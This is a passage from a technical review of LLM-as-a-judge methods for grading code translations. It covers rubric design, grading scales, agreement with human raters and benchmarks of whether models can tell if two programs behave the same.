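GPT-4 got more programs right, but the small trained model was slightly closer to the human style. With a single mixed score, their ranking would depend on how much weight the judge happened to give to style. With separate scores, a company can apply its own priorities.

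Separate scores for behaviour and structure are also easier to check, because tests can show whether the judge was right about behaviour. If the judge gives a single combined score of 2 to a translation that passes every test, nobody can tell whether it wrongly suspected a bug or correctly noticed a different structure.

Wang and colleagues use separate scores for two aspects and a third for overall quality. An overall score is useful for ranking, but the rater still decides how much each aspect counts towards it.

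Users can also combine separate scores by a fixed formula, which *Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation* does for programs that run many calculations at once. It builds a training reward from several signals:

$$S = 0.30\,C + 0.25\,E + 0.45\,A.$$

$C$ is 1 if the translation compiles, and $E$ is 1 if it runs without crashing; otherwise each is 0. $A$ is a weighted average of the other available checks, usually a pass-or-fail test of the program's behaviour, its similarity to a reference translation and a score from GPT-5-mini. With these three checks, the GPT-5-mini score makes up about a tenth of the total. These weights limit the total to 0.21 for a translation that doesn't compile and to 0.76 for one that compiles and runs but gives wrong results.

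The paper also compared this mixture with its parts, using each version as the reward to train a small model that guided Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, through 76 translation tasks. With the full mixture, 42.1% of the translations compiled, ran and passed the behaviour checks, compared with 26.8% using only the signals from running the code and 29.4% using only the others, which included GPT-5-mini's score. So mixing two kinds of evidence can make a better training signal than either alone. The experiment doesn't show how much the judge contributed, because its score was always grouped with two other signals.

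### Scales that put behaviour first

IBM's seven-point scale for COBOL-to-Java translation also covers both behaviour and style, but keeps them in order. Froimovich and colleagues developed it with experts who had graded the translator's output by hand. In shortened form:

| Score | The translation |
|---|---|
| 1 | makes no real attempt |
| 2 | relies on invented classes or methods and can't be repaired |
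| 3 | is partly right, but needs major work |
| 4 | is mostly right, but needs moderate work |
| 5 | is mostly accurate and needs minimal work |
| 6 | is functionally equivalent, but wordy, unidiomatic or padded with harmless inventions |
| 7 | is fully accurate, equivalent, concise and idiomatic |

Every translation with a functional error scores 5 or less, and every functionally equivalent one scores 6 or 7. The scale therefore covers translations that closely copy the COBOL but contain a bug. Style only separates 6 from 7, and it counts in the opposite direction from the 1-to-5 prompt. A 7 goes to a translation that reads like natural Java, whether or not it looks like the COBOL.

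The weakness of this scale is that the work needed to fix a bug is a poor guide to the harm it can do. The copied `n % 10` takes one extra line to repair, so it would get a 5 in both a toy program and a payment system. The descriptions also cover only the effort of fixing a bug, and finding one like this may take more work than fixing it.

The instructions around a scale can also change its meaning. Under IBM's prompt, the judge first scores the correctness of the control flow, which is the order in which a program carries out its steps, and then the translation as a whole. A wrong remainder isn't a control-flow error, so a judge that followed the first instruction strictly could ignore it. The judge must also count any Java code without a source in the COBOL as a hallucination. Under such a rule, the branch that fixes the remainder would be a hallucination, though presumably harmless.

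*Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* uses a second IBM scale, which runs from 0 to 100. Equivalent code scores 90 to 100 if it is concise and idiomatic, and 75 to 89 if it is wordy or unidiomatic. A translation with minor problems that a developer could fix with modest effort scores 50 to 74, one with major errors scores 25 to 49, and largely incorrect code scores 1 to 24. Code that is empty, broken, unrelated or non-functional scores 0. The wording is ambiguous for some errors. For example, a missing semicolon makes a Java program non-functional but takes a few seconds to fix, so the program could score 0 or 74.

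The judge prompt in *Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation* leaves style out altogether, or nearly so. Its bands run from 0 to 1:

- up to 0.20 for translations that are incorrect or not on the right track
- 0.21 to 0.50 for major issues
- 0.51 to 0.80 for mostly correct code with minor issues
- 0.81 and above for strong and faithful translations

The prompt instructs GPT-5-mini to ignore style and focus on logic and correctness. It makes an exception for the placement of certain compiler directives, because a misplaced one can change what parallel code does. But the prompt also calls for a score based on "overall quality" without defining the term, so style could still affect the score.

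If negative numbers are valid inputs, the two C versions get roughly these grades on each scale. The grades come from reading the descriptions, not from running a judge.

| Scale | C, copied | C, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1-to-5 prompt | no level fits | 2, 3 or 4 |
| IBM, 1 to 7 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
| IBM, 0 to 100 | 50–74 | 75–100 |
| Parallel code, 0 to 1 | 0.51–0.80 | 0.81–1.00 |

The last three wordings all put the correct version first. Better wording can't guarantee that a judge will detect the bug, but it does make clear how to score the bug once detected.

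### Capping the grade when the code doesn't compile

A rubric can limit the grade using facts that don't need a judge, such as whether the code compiles. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) studies the translation of theorems from English into Lean 4, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The paper's judge, GPT-5.2, received the theorem, the Lean code and a note of whether the code compiled, and graded the translation from 0 to 10. The rubric in the appendix allows a grade of at most 3 if the code doesn't compile. A grade of 4 to 6 means that the code compiles but has a materially different meaning, 7 or 8 means a noticeable mismatch, 9 a tiny one and 10 a full match.

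The paper's main text and appendix set different thresholds for a faithful translation. In the main text, code that doesn't compile scores 0, and a translation must score above 9 to count as faithful. The appendix accepts 9 or above. Because grades are whole numbers, the main text's rule requires a 10, while the appendix's rule also accepts translations with a tiny mismatch. A paper that reports a share of "faithful" translations needs to state this threshold exactly.

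A compile cap like this would have lowered the score in IBM's example. Froimovich and colleagues planted three faults in the Java translation of the customer-record program, and their judge found only one and gave the program a 5 out of 7. The faults it missed included an undeclared variable, which stops the program from compiling. A 5 is still defensible on the seven-point scale, because a developer could fix all three faults in minutes. With the cap, the same program would score near the bottom. Neither score is wrong, because the 5 estimates the work left to do and the capped score shows whether the program is usable today.

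Code that compiles can still be unfaithful, though. With all its tools switched on, the Lean system produced code that compiled for 358 of 400 theorems, but GPT-5.2 and a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both accepted only 242 of these as faithful. The copied `n % 10` also compiles, so a compile cap wouldn't affect its grade. For program translation, a stronger rule would cap the grade when the translation fails a test. This would fill the empty cell in the 1-to-5 rubric by giving a 1 to a near-copy that returns the wrong result for −7.

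The drawback of a cap is that any mistake in the testing set-up leads to a low grade. Rabbi and colleagues found correct C translations that failed to build only because the test script hadn't linked the mathematics library. The prompt for parallel code instead includes an instruction for the judge to assume a reasonable completion if the code is cut off or lacks its opening `include` lines. This makes sense there because the prompt includes only the first 8,000 characters of each program and the reward counts compilation separately.

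### Does the range of numbers matter?

The designer of a rubric has to choose a range as well as the wording. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) tested how agreement with human raters differs between scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100.

Twelve graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. Every rater used all three ranges. The students used each range in a separate session, about a week or more apart, to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores. Raters could give fractional scores on every range, so a 0-to-5 rater could be as precise as a 0-to-100 rater.

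The team then compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation. They also measured the average gap between the two as a share of the range.

| Range | Intraclass correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Overall, the 0-to-5 range came closest to the human ratings, with a small lead over 0 to 100, and 0 to 10 was the weakest. The 0-to-5 range was best on four of the six benchmarks. The 0-to-100 range did better for judging how similar two sentences are (0.928 against 0.905), and 0 to 10 did better for judging answers to the general chatbot questions in MT-Bench (0.570 against 0.517). Each benchmark had only 25 items, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

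The choice of model affected agreement with the students more than the choice of range did. On the 0-to-5 range, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.816 and Mistral 7B's was 0.596, a difference of 0.22. Agreement on the best and worst ranges in the table differs by less than 0.05.

None of the six benchmarks tests code translation. Five cover sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness and summaries. The sixth, MT-Bench, includes some coding questions, but Li and colleagues don't report those results separately. Their 0-to-5 range, unlike the 1-to-5 prompt, allows zero and fractions, and several of their prompts list things to consider without describing what each score means. The study mildly supports a short range over 0 to 10, but it can't show whether five described levels are better than IBM's seven for grading a translation. The study of scales by Liu and colleagues, which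 found no single best range, is another reason for caution.

Li and colleagues also rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and checked whether they were consistent across the three ranges. The average intraclass correlation was 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's was only 0.479. So an 8 out of 10 isn't reliably the same judgement as a 4 out of 5, even from the same model. A team that changes the range of its rubric has to set its pass mark again from new ratings, because converting the old one by arithmetic may pass a different set of translations.

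## How closely do the scores match those of human raters?

Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the scores from their 1-to-5 prompt with human ratings, so the closest evidence comes from a study with a different prompt. Wang and colleagues had two people and a range of automatic judges grade the same 150 code translations. Their best judge, which ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the human scores. They concluded that such judges can potentially replace human evaluators in some software tasks.

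The literature review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) calls model judges particularly effective for translation and cites a single result, the 0.81, as its evidence.

### The translation experiment

The programs come from CodeTransOcean, a benchmark that draws on Rosetta Code, a website where volunteers solve the same small tasks in many programming languages. Wang and colleagues took 50 translation tasks in Java, Python, C and C++, the languages their raters knew, and excluded any whose source program or reference answer was longer than 1,536 tokens. For each task, three models chosen at random from a pool of 12 each wrote a translation. All 12 were open code models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, released between August 2023 and September 2024.

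The two raters saw the source, the translation and the reference answer. Each gave a score from 1 to 5 for consistency with the source, another for readability and idiomatic usage, and then an overall score. A 5 meant a nearly perfect translation, a 4 meant minor problems, a 3 meant major problems in code that still made sense, and a 2 or 1 meant practically useless code. The human score was the mean of the two overall scores. The paper does not describe any test runs of the code.

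The prompted judges got the source, the translation and the same two aspects, but not the reference answer. GPT-4o judged in three ways:

- In the plain version, it answered once, scoring the two aspects before giving an overall score.
- In G-Eval, it first wrote its own list of evaluation steps, which then became part of the prompt. It graded each translation 20 times with random sampling, and the 20 scores were averaged.
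- In BatchEval, it graded ten translations at a time, over five rounds. The method mixes the batches so that each one contains a spread of scores, which gives the model something to compare each translation with.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) designed G-Eval for summaries and dialogue. They had noticed that models often give nearly everything the same digit, such as a 3, and rarely use decimals even when asked to, so they used the expected score, which Zhang and colleagues later applied to code. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so the team estimated them from 20 samples. The probabilities and the self-written steps each made little difference on a set of news summaries: GPT-4's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.514 with the full method, 0.502 without the probabilities and 0.500 without the steps.

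### The results for translation

The table shows how well the main methods matched the mean human score. The top row compares the two raters with each other.

| Judge | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater against the other | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| BatchEval with GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
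| DeepSeek-V2.5 (2024), plain | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16B, 2024), plain | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Prometheus 2 (47B, 2024), trained as a judge | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| ChrF++, a text-comparison formula | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Auto-J (13B, 2023), trained as a judge | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the prompting method. BatchEval requires five rounds of grading, and its lead of 0.02 over plain GPT-4o could easily be chance.

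G-Eval is the closest of these methods to the 1-to-5 prompt, because the judge gives the score before any explanation and the result is an average over possible scores. It did slightly worse than a single printed score from plain GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues point out that putting the score first limits how much the model can use reasoning. Given such small differences, averaging seems to have given no visible benefit here.

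The results for smaller models are a reason to be cautious about copying the F2STrans set-up, which used a judge with only seven billion parameters. The 16-billion-parameter model in this study did much worse than GPT-4o, even though it specialises in code. Special training improved Auto-J by 0.13 over its base model, Llama 2, and Prometheus 2 by 0.05 over Mixtral, but that training mostly covered ordinary language tasks, and both models stayed far behind the large general ones. Some of the gap may also come from formatting, because the study gave a score of −1 to any answer from which it couldn't extract a valid number.

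ChrF++ is a weak baseline in this test because the reference answers are independent solutions to the same task. They can differ from the source in both method and behaviour, while the models' translations tend to copy the source line by line, so a good translation may look nothing like its reference. Beating ChrF++ here shows that reading the source helps, but it is weak evidence that a model could replace human experts.

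### How close is "near-human"?

Wang and colleagues describe the best results as near-human. BatchEval's correlation with the human raters is lower than the raters' correlation with each other by 0.05 on Pearson, 0.09 on Spearman and 0.12 on Kendall. Spearman and Kendall compare how the translations are ranked, so the claim is weaker for ranking.

The comparison also favours the judge. The 0.86 compares one person with another, while the 0.81 compares the judge with the average of two people, and averaging cancels some of their individual errors. We can correct for this. If the two raters' scores have the same spread and correlate at $r$ with each other, then

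$$\text{judge's average correlation with one rater} = \text{correlation with their mean} \times \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}.$$

With $r = 0.86$, $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$ is 0.96, so BatchEval's correlation with a single rater is about 0.78. The two human raters correlate at 0.86 with each other, so the gap is 0.08, compared with 0.05 when BatchEval is measured against their mean. A third person who correlated at 0.86 with each rater would reach about 0.89 against their mean.

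If the 150 translations were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.81 would run from 0.75 to 0.86. The interval is probably somewhat wider, because there are three translations from each of only 50 sources.

The large judges also agreed with one another more than they agreed with people. Any two methods that used GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V2.5 had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.83, but each method's correlation with the human scores was only 0.62 to 0.74. If plain GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 shared only what they had in common with the raters, their correlation would be less than 0.5. They must share some other tendencies, which averaging the two models' scores wouldn't remove.

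### Other software tasks

The same judges did much worse on two other tasks, writing code from a description and summarising code in words. These are the Pearson correlations:

| | Translation | Code generation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater against the other | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Best model judge | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| ChrF++ | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

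The human raters agreed fairly well with one another about summaries, so the task wasn't entirely subjective. GPT-4o's scores seem to reflect different criteria for a good summary. In one case, it gave a 5 to a step-by-step account of a Java method, while the human raters gave it 2.75 because they wanted a short description of the method's purpose.

Something similar could happen with translation if a company wants natural Java and the judge gives higher scores to close copies of the COBOL. The 0.81 therefore applies to what the raters in this study considered good, and a company with different priorities would need its own ratings.

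### Comparing two translations

Wang and colleagues also tested the judges on pairwise comparison. Each source had three translations, which made three pairs per source and 150 in all, and each judge received every pair in both orders. The human scores determined the right answer for each pair, and nearly equal scores counted as a tie.

| Judge | Accuracy | Same verdict after the swap, as reported |
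|---|---|---|
| BatchEval with GPT-4o | 65.3% | 21.3% |
| G-Eval with GPT-4o | 64.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 57.3% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 51.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama 2 (13B, 2023) | 36.0% | 78.7% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Taken at face value, GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders only 13% of the time, which would make it useless for comparisons. But the two columns contradict each other. When a judge changes its verdict after the swap, at most one of the two verdicts can be right. If GPT-4o was consistent on 20 of the 150 pairs, it could get at most 40 verdicts right on those pairs and 130 on the others. That makes 170 out of 300, or 56.7%, which is less than its reported accuracy. For BatchEval the maximum would be 60.7%, and the reported figure is 65.3%. (The accuracy must cover both orders, because 150 verdicts can't produce DeepSeek-V2.5's figure of exactly 51.00%.)

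One possible explanation is that the last column counts how often a judge repeated its answer, "First" or "Second", after the translations swapped places. A consistent judge should change its answer, so a low figure would be a good sign. This would also explain why Llama 2, which barely beat guessing, has the highest figure, since a model that almost always answers "First" will repeat itself almost every time. Other studies of model judges have found order effects, but the 13% isn't reliable evidence of their size here.

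The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because the published table doesn't show how often each judge declared a tie. Ties make up about a third of the human answers, so a judge that never declares a tie can't get much above 67%. If GPT-4o never declared one, its 57% would mean that it picked the right winner in about 86% of the pairs that had a winner. G-Eval had an advantage because the team set its threshold so that about a third of its verdicts were ties. The paper's advice to prefer individual scoring may be right, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

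### A random-number generator with the wrong numbers

One translation from the study shows how a judge can match the human score without finding every error. The source is a C program that makes its own pseudo-random numbers. It starts from the seed 675248, and each new number is

$$\text{next} = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{seed}^2}{1000} \right\rfloor \bmod 1{,}000{,}000.$$

The C program always prints the same five numbers, beginning with 959861 and 333139. The Python translation stores the seed in a variable but never uses it, so its five calls to `random.randint(0, 1000000)` produce different numbers on every run. It can also print 1,000,000, which the C version can't.

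GPT-4o detected that one translation had replaced the original algorithm with a library function, and scored it 2 for consistency and 3 for readability. Its overall score of 3 was close to the human score of 3.25, but it did not detect an error in the range.

The range error does little harm by comparison, since the extra number would come up about once in a million draws. The middling scores from both the judge and the people are more striking, because the translation would fail any comparison of outputs. The source has only one correct output, and the Python program has almost no chance of printing it, so the translation is a complete failure under computational accuracy. The raters presumably gave it some credit because it is tidy code that still prints five random-looking numbers.

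A judge's scores can agree closely with those of human raters and still poorly measure functional equivalence. If the raters score a kind of error too generously, a judge that matches them will too.

### Can the judge replace the raters?

Later papers disagree about how far the study supports this. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) concludes that the study doesn't prove that judges can safely replace people, because the judges' accuracy varied a lot between tasks and the human scores came from only two people. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) accepts that the correlation is fairly high but stresses the remaining disagreements.

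The mix of translations also matters. The 12 models ranged from very small to medium-sized, so some of their translations were probably hopeless and others nearly perfect, and telling these apart is easy. Correlations fall when the items are more alike. If a judge's errors stay the same size while the spread of true quality shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

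Halving the spread in translation quality would reduce the correlation with human raters from 0.81 to 0.57. A company in late 2026 would probably be grading a much stronger translator, whose mistakes are fewer and harder to see. The programs were also short, and because they came from a public website, the judge may have seen many of the tasks in training.

The results don't establish whether the judge was lenient. The paper shows that GPT-4o's scores and the human scores peak in a similar part of the scale, which is evidence against a large constant gap between them. But it doesn't report how often the judge gave exactly the human score, or how often it gave a 4 to a translation that people considered useless. There could be many such cases even with a correlation of 0.79. If the judge's scores were adjusted using the best-fitting straight line, the typical error would still be about 60%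 of the standard deviation of the human scores.

A better human benchmark would also need more than two people rating by themselves. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) recommends that raters first study the C code and agree on how a skilled Rust developer would translate it. They should then score independently, write down a reason for each score and discuss any large disagreements. The paper recommends this procedure only for rating how natural the Rust looks, but the same steps would suit ratings of fidelity.

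### Newer judges and human disagreement

A search of preprints in December 2026 found no repeat of the translation experiment with a 2026 model. The nearest newer results come from other tasks. In *DevBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, scored code completions, in which a model continues a program that somebody has started. On 450 completions, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the average of three human raters, ranging from 0.74 for C# to 0.87 for Python. There were large disagreements between the judge and the human raters on 50 completions, or 11%. This rate is more useful than the correlation for deciding how many scores to double-check.

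He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested whether model judges match people. To make the comparison fair, they held out each human rater in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the others, so that the person and the judge were both compared with a pooled score. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha on code summaries, commit messages (the notes programmers write to explain a change) and the readability of Java code.

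| What people rated | Matched human baseline | Best judge in the original study | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of summaries, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Content of summaries, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 (GPT-4) | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.78 | 0.75 (GPT-4) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
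| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 (Mistral Large) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Every judge in the table falls below the human baseline. On readability, a held-out rater reaches 0.40 against the median of the others, while Mistral Large reaches 0.28. With only 124 pieces of code, that gap could be chance. The nine raters agreed with one another at only 0.23, so using that figure as the baseline would make Mistral Large appear to beat them.

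The way researchers pick disputed items can also make a judge look better than human raters. On Java summaries where all three raters gave different scores, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.43 higher than the human baseline. He, Shan and colleagues then put a human rater in the judge's place and picked summaries on which the other two raters disagreed, and the human judge came out 0.48 ahead. Choosing items because certain raters disagree on them makes those raters look worse, whether they are compared with a model or another person.

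They also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which gives less weight to disputed items. For item $i$, let $C_i$ be the average distance between the human scores, $D_i$ the judge's average distance from them, and $R_i$ the average distance of a random scorer that uses each grade as often as people do. Then

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - C_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - C_i).$$

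A random scorer gets about 0 and the human reference is 1. If three people all give a 5 and the judge gives a 4, the judge is one point away. A scorer that used all five grades equally often would be two points away on average, so the judge gets half the credit on this item. An item has no weight if people disagree on it more than random scores would. In rating how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, GPT-4 got 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.8 got 0.76. In rating how well they describe the change, GPT-4 got 0.75 and Claude Opus 4.8 got 0.79.

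Surprisingly, the newer models show no consistent gain, perhaps partly because of how the comparison was set up. The older judges were the best of several in the original studies, chosen using the same human ratings, and the newer ones had to use prompts selected for the older ones. Krippendorff's alpha also falls when a judge's scores differ from the raters' by a constant amount, so a newer model could do worse just by being stricter. The study shows that a stronger model won't automatically match a particular group of raters, not that the newer models are worse at understanding code.

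How this carries over to translation depends on what the score measures. When two raters disagree about whether a translation behaves like its source, at least one of them is wrong, and a better judge could agree with the one who is right. When they disagree about whether the code reads like natural Java, both views may be reasonable. The overall score in the translation study covered both kinds of question. The study also can't provide a matched baseline because it had only two raters, and leaving one out leaves a single rater's scores rather than an average.

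### Finding security flaws in translations

Judges are easier to check against experts when the question is narrower. *When Code Crosses Borders* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied whether translation creates or preserves security vulnerabilities. Several models independently examined each translation, guided by an expert-labelled example of the same type of weakness. If they disagreed, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, made the final decision.

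The team tested this system on 60 translations into Python that people had checked for vulnerabilities. Its F1 score was 79.2%, compared with 42.5% to 57.2% for four existing security tools. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of real flaws found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.826 \times 0.760}{0.826 + 0.760} = 0.792.$$

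The percentages fit a judge that found 19 of 25 vulnerable programs and raised four false alarms. With so few programs, the true recall could plausibly be from 57% to 89%. The judge also had a hint about the type of weakness to look for, which someone grading an ordinary translation wouldn't have. The 79.2% is a good result for this task, but it doesn't measure how accurate 1-to-5 fidelity scores are.

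The study also had thirty developers look for vulnerabilities in eight translated samples. Their average accuracy was 49.6%, so a judge that only matched the average developer would be of little use for finding such flaws. Senior developers reached 67.2%, but took 639 seconds on average, compared with 245 for juniors. The experts who labelled the main dataset had much more help. They knew where the flaw or its fix was in the source, two of them worked independently on each translation, and a third settled disagreements.

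## Can a model tell by reading whether two programs behave the same?

An LLM judge that doesn't run the code has to predict what the code would do. If it predicts badly, the behavioural part of its fidelity score is unreliable, even if the rubric is good and the score agrees well with human raters.

Predicting behaviour is hard because functional equivalence covers every valid input. This translation looks perfect:

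```
Python:  def total(a, b): return a + b
Java:    int total(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
```

The two functions agree for small numbers. But a Java `int` can't go above 2,147,483,647, so adding two billion to itself overflows and gives −294,967,296, while Python gives four billion. To catch this, the judge has to consider large inputs, apply Java's limit to them and determine whether they are valid. Rounding and remainders can also differ between the languages, as in the dial example, and so can error handling. Dividing 1.0 by 0.0 stops a Python program with an error, while Java returns "Infinity" and continues.

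Library functions are even harder, because the judge can't see their code. Sun and colleagues describe a case where o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, wrongly called two programs equivalent. It had assumed that a library's binary search would return one particular position in a list, but the function may return any matching position when the list contains duplicates.

### Pairs with a known answer

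Researchers test this by giving models pairs of programs already known to behave the same or differently. For *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) built 2,400 pairs in six groups of 400. Half the pairs in each group are equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. The team tested 17 models, the newest of which was o3-mini from January 2025.

| Group | How the equivalent pairs arose | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
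|---|---|---|---|
| C | a compiler removed code that had no effect | 47.9% | 68.8% (o3-mini) |
| CUDA, for graphics processors | a compiler arranged the same calculation in two ways | 52.4% | 62.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| x86-64 assembly | an optimizer rewrote a program and proved the result equivalent | 65.8% | 84.5% (o3-mini) |
| Python, different algorithms | two people solved the same contest problem | 67.3% | 84.2% (o3-mini) |
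| Python, renamed variables | a tool renamed the variables | 76.4% | 91.5% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Python, both changes | two people's solutions, with variables renamed | 67.0% | 83.2% (o3-mini) |

To make the pairs that behave differently, the team removed C code that had an effect, paired unrelated CUDA calculations and used assembly rewrites that had failed tests. For Python, they paired an accepted contest solution with a rejected one.

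Overall, o3-mini did best with 78.0%. On CUDA, it recognised 90.5% of the different pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, because a reorganised calculation looks so unlike the original. The different pairs are easier to recognise because they compute different things altogether. Li and colleagues also took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and made two broken versions, each by deleting a command in a different place that makes parallel threads wait for one another. It called both versions equivalent, and found the problem once they hinted at the missing command. Two examples prove little, but in both o3-mini accepted a broken program that closely resembled the original.

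### Small edits that break a program

The main worry in translation is a near-copy with a bug, which *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* tests on a larger scale with its benchmark, CETBench. Each item starts with two Python programs from programming contests, to which the team applied one to five small edits. Each of the seven kinds of edit has a harmless version and a breaking one. For example, one harmless edit negates an `if` condition and swaps the two branches, which preserves the program's behavior. The breaking version negates the condition without swapping the branches. The team ran the edited programs on the contest's test cases to confirm each label.

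The table shows how often four models gave the right answer after the edits.

| Starting pair and edits | Right answer | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (2024) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | GPT-5-nano (August 2025) | GPT-5.1 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical programs, harmless edits | equivalent | 98.0% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Identical programs, breaking edits | different | 30.5% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
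| Two correct solutions, harmless edits | equivalent | 76.9% | 71.8% | 70.7% | 54.8% |
| Two correct solutions, breaking edits | different | 39.7% | 77.4% | 78.4% | 92.6% |
| A correct and a wrong solution, harmless edits | different | 47.6% | 72.2% | 89.8% | 88.2% |

The second row is the closest to a translation that copies its source but contains a bug. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B missed about 70% of these bugs, while GPT-5.1 missed only 7%. Zhang and colleagues used a 7B Qwen2.5 model as the judge in F2STrans, so it may well have given such pairs high scores and left the tests to remove them.

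GPT-5.1 has the opposite weakness. It accepted barely half of the pairs in which two people had written correct solutions differently, fewer than GPT-4o did. This strictness explains part of its success in the fourth row, because it had already rejected about half of those pairs before anyone changed them to behave differently. The team also read some of the models' explanations and found that many correct rejections had a wrong reason, such as that the programs used different algorithms.

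Some of GPT-5.1's rejections may have been justified, though. CETBench doesn't show the models the contest problem, so they can't know which inputs are valid and may reject a pair because the programs differ on an invalid input. The 1-to-5 prompt can lead to the same kind of false fail.

Training on pairs of this kind helped a small judge, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, catch 82.7% of the bugs in otherwise identical programs, up from 30.5%. But on unedited pairs in which one solution was wrong because of a contestant's own mistake, its accuracy rose only from about 43% to 46%. It seems to have learnt to recognise the seven edits more than to find bugs in general.

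### Pairs in two languages

The same paper also pairs Java programs with Python ones. Before any edits, GPT-4o accepted about 66% of the equivalent Java–Python pairs and 73% of the equivalent Python-only pairs. It also rejected more of the pairs that contained a wrong solution, 76% compared with 67% for Python-only pairs. For this model, using two languages mostly made it more likely to answer "different".

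Sun and colleagues tested o4-mini on PolyHuman, a collection of contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. For each problem and language, they took two correct solutions and one incorrect one. When the two programs were in different languages, o4-mini accepted 81% to 85% of equivalent pairs and rejected 87% to 93% of non-equivalent pairs, depending on the languages. It did about as well when both programs were in the same language. Some smaller models' answers seem to depend very little on the code. Mistral 7B, from 2024, labeled at least 99.5% of equivalent pairs and about 99% of non-equivalent pairs as equivalent.

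o4-mini made both kinds of error more often on harder problems. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent same-language pairs that it accepted fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the share of non-equivalent pairs that it accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. It was also more likely to call two programs equivalent if they looked similar, even after controlling for the true answer, difficulty, language and length. The true answer had a much larger effect than similarity, so o4-mini did much more than match text. But when asked about 900 pairs three times each, it changed its verdict on 18% of them.

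To find out why o4-mini failed, Sun and colleagues studied 81 pairs that it had repeatedly misjudged. Asking it to reason step by step fixed nine. They attributed 21 of the remaining 72 to missed details, such as a variable that one program updates inside a loop and the other doesn't, and 11 to misunderstandings of a language feature or built-in function. In another 17, o4-mini's verdict was defensible and the label was wrong.

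The team then gave the 72 hard pairs to two newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the label on 36, Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 31, and neither agreed on 24. The team had selected these pairs because o4-mini failed on them, so the counts don't measure the newer models' overall accuracy.

PolyHuman's programs were written independently by different people, so the two programs in a pair usually look less alike than a source program and its machine translation. A model should therefore recognise a correct translation more easily than it recognises two PolyHuman programs that behave the same, but it should also be more likely to mistake a wrong translation for a correct one.

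### Models released in 2026

The newest measurements come from *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (November 2026), which used 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two invented languages so that models couldn't rely on familiar conventions. The first language replaces the usual operators with odd symbols. The second also reverses every condition, so an `if` runs its first branch when the condition is false.

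The models first gave a verdict and explained it in ordinary words. Separately, they had to write a formal proof of equivalence, which software checked. Each proof relates a piece of one program to a piece of the other, states what must hold before and after both pieces run, and joins the pieces.

| Model | Right verdict, odd symbols | Right verdict, reversed conditions | Valid proof at first attempt, both languages |
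|---|---|---|---|
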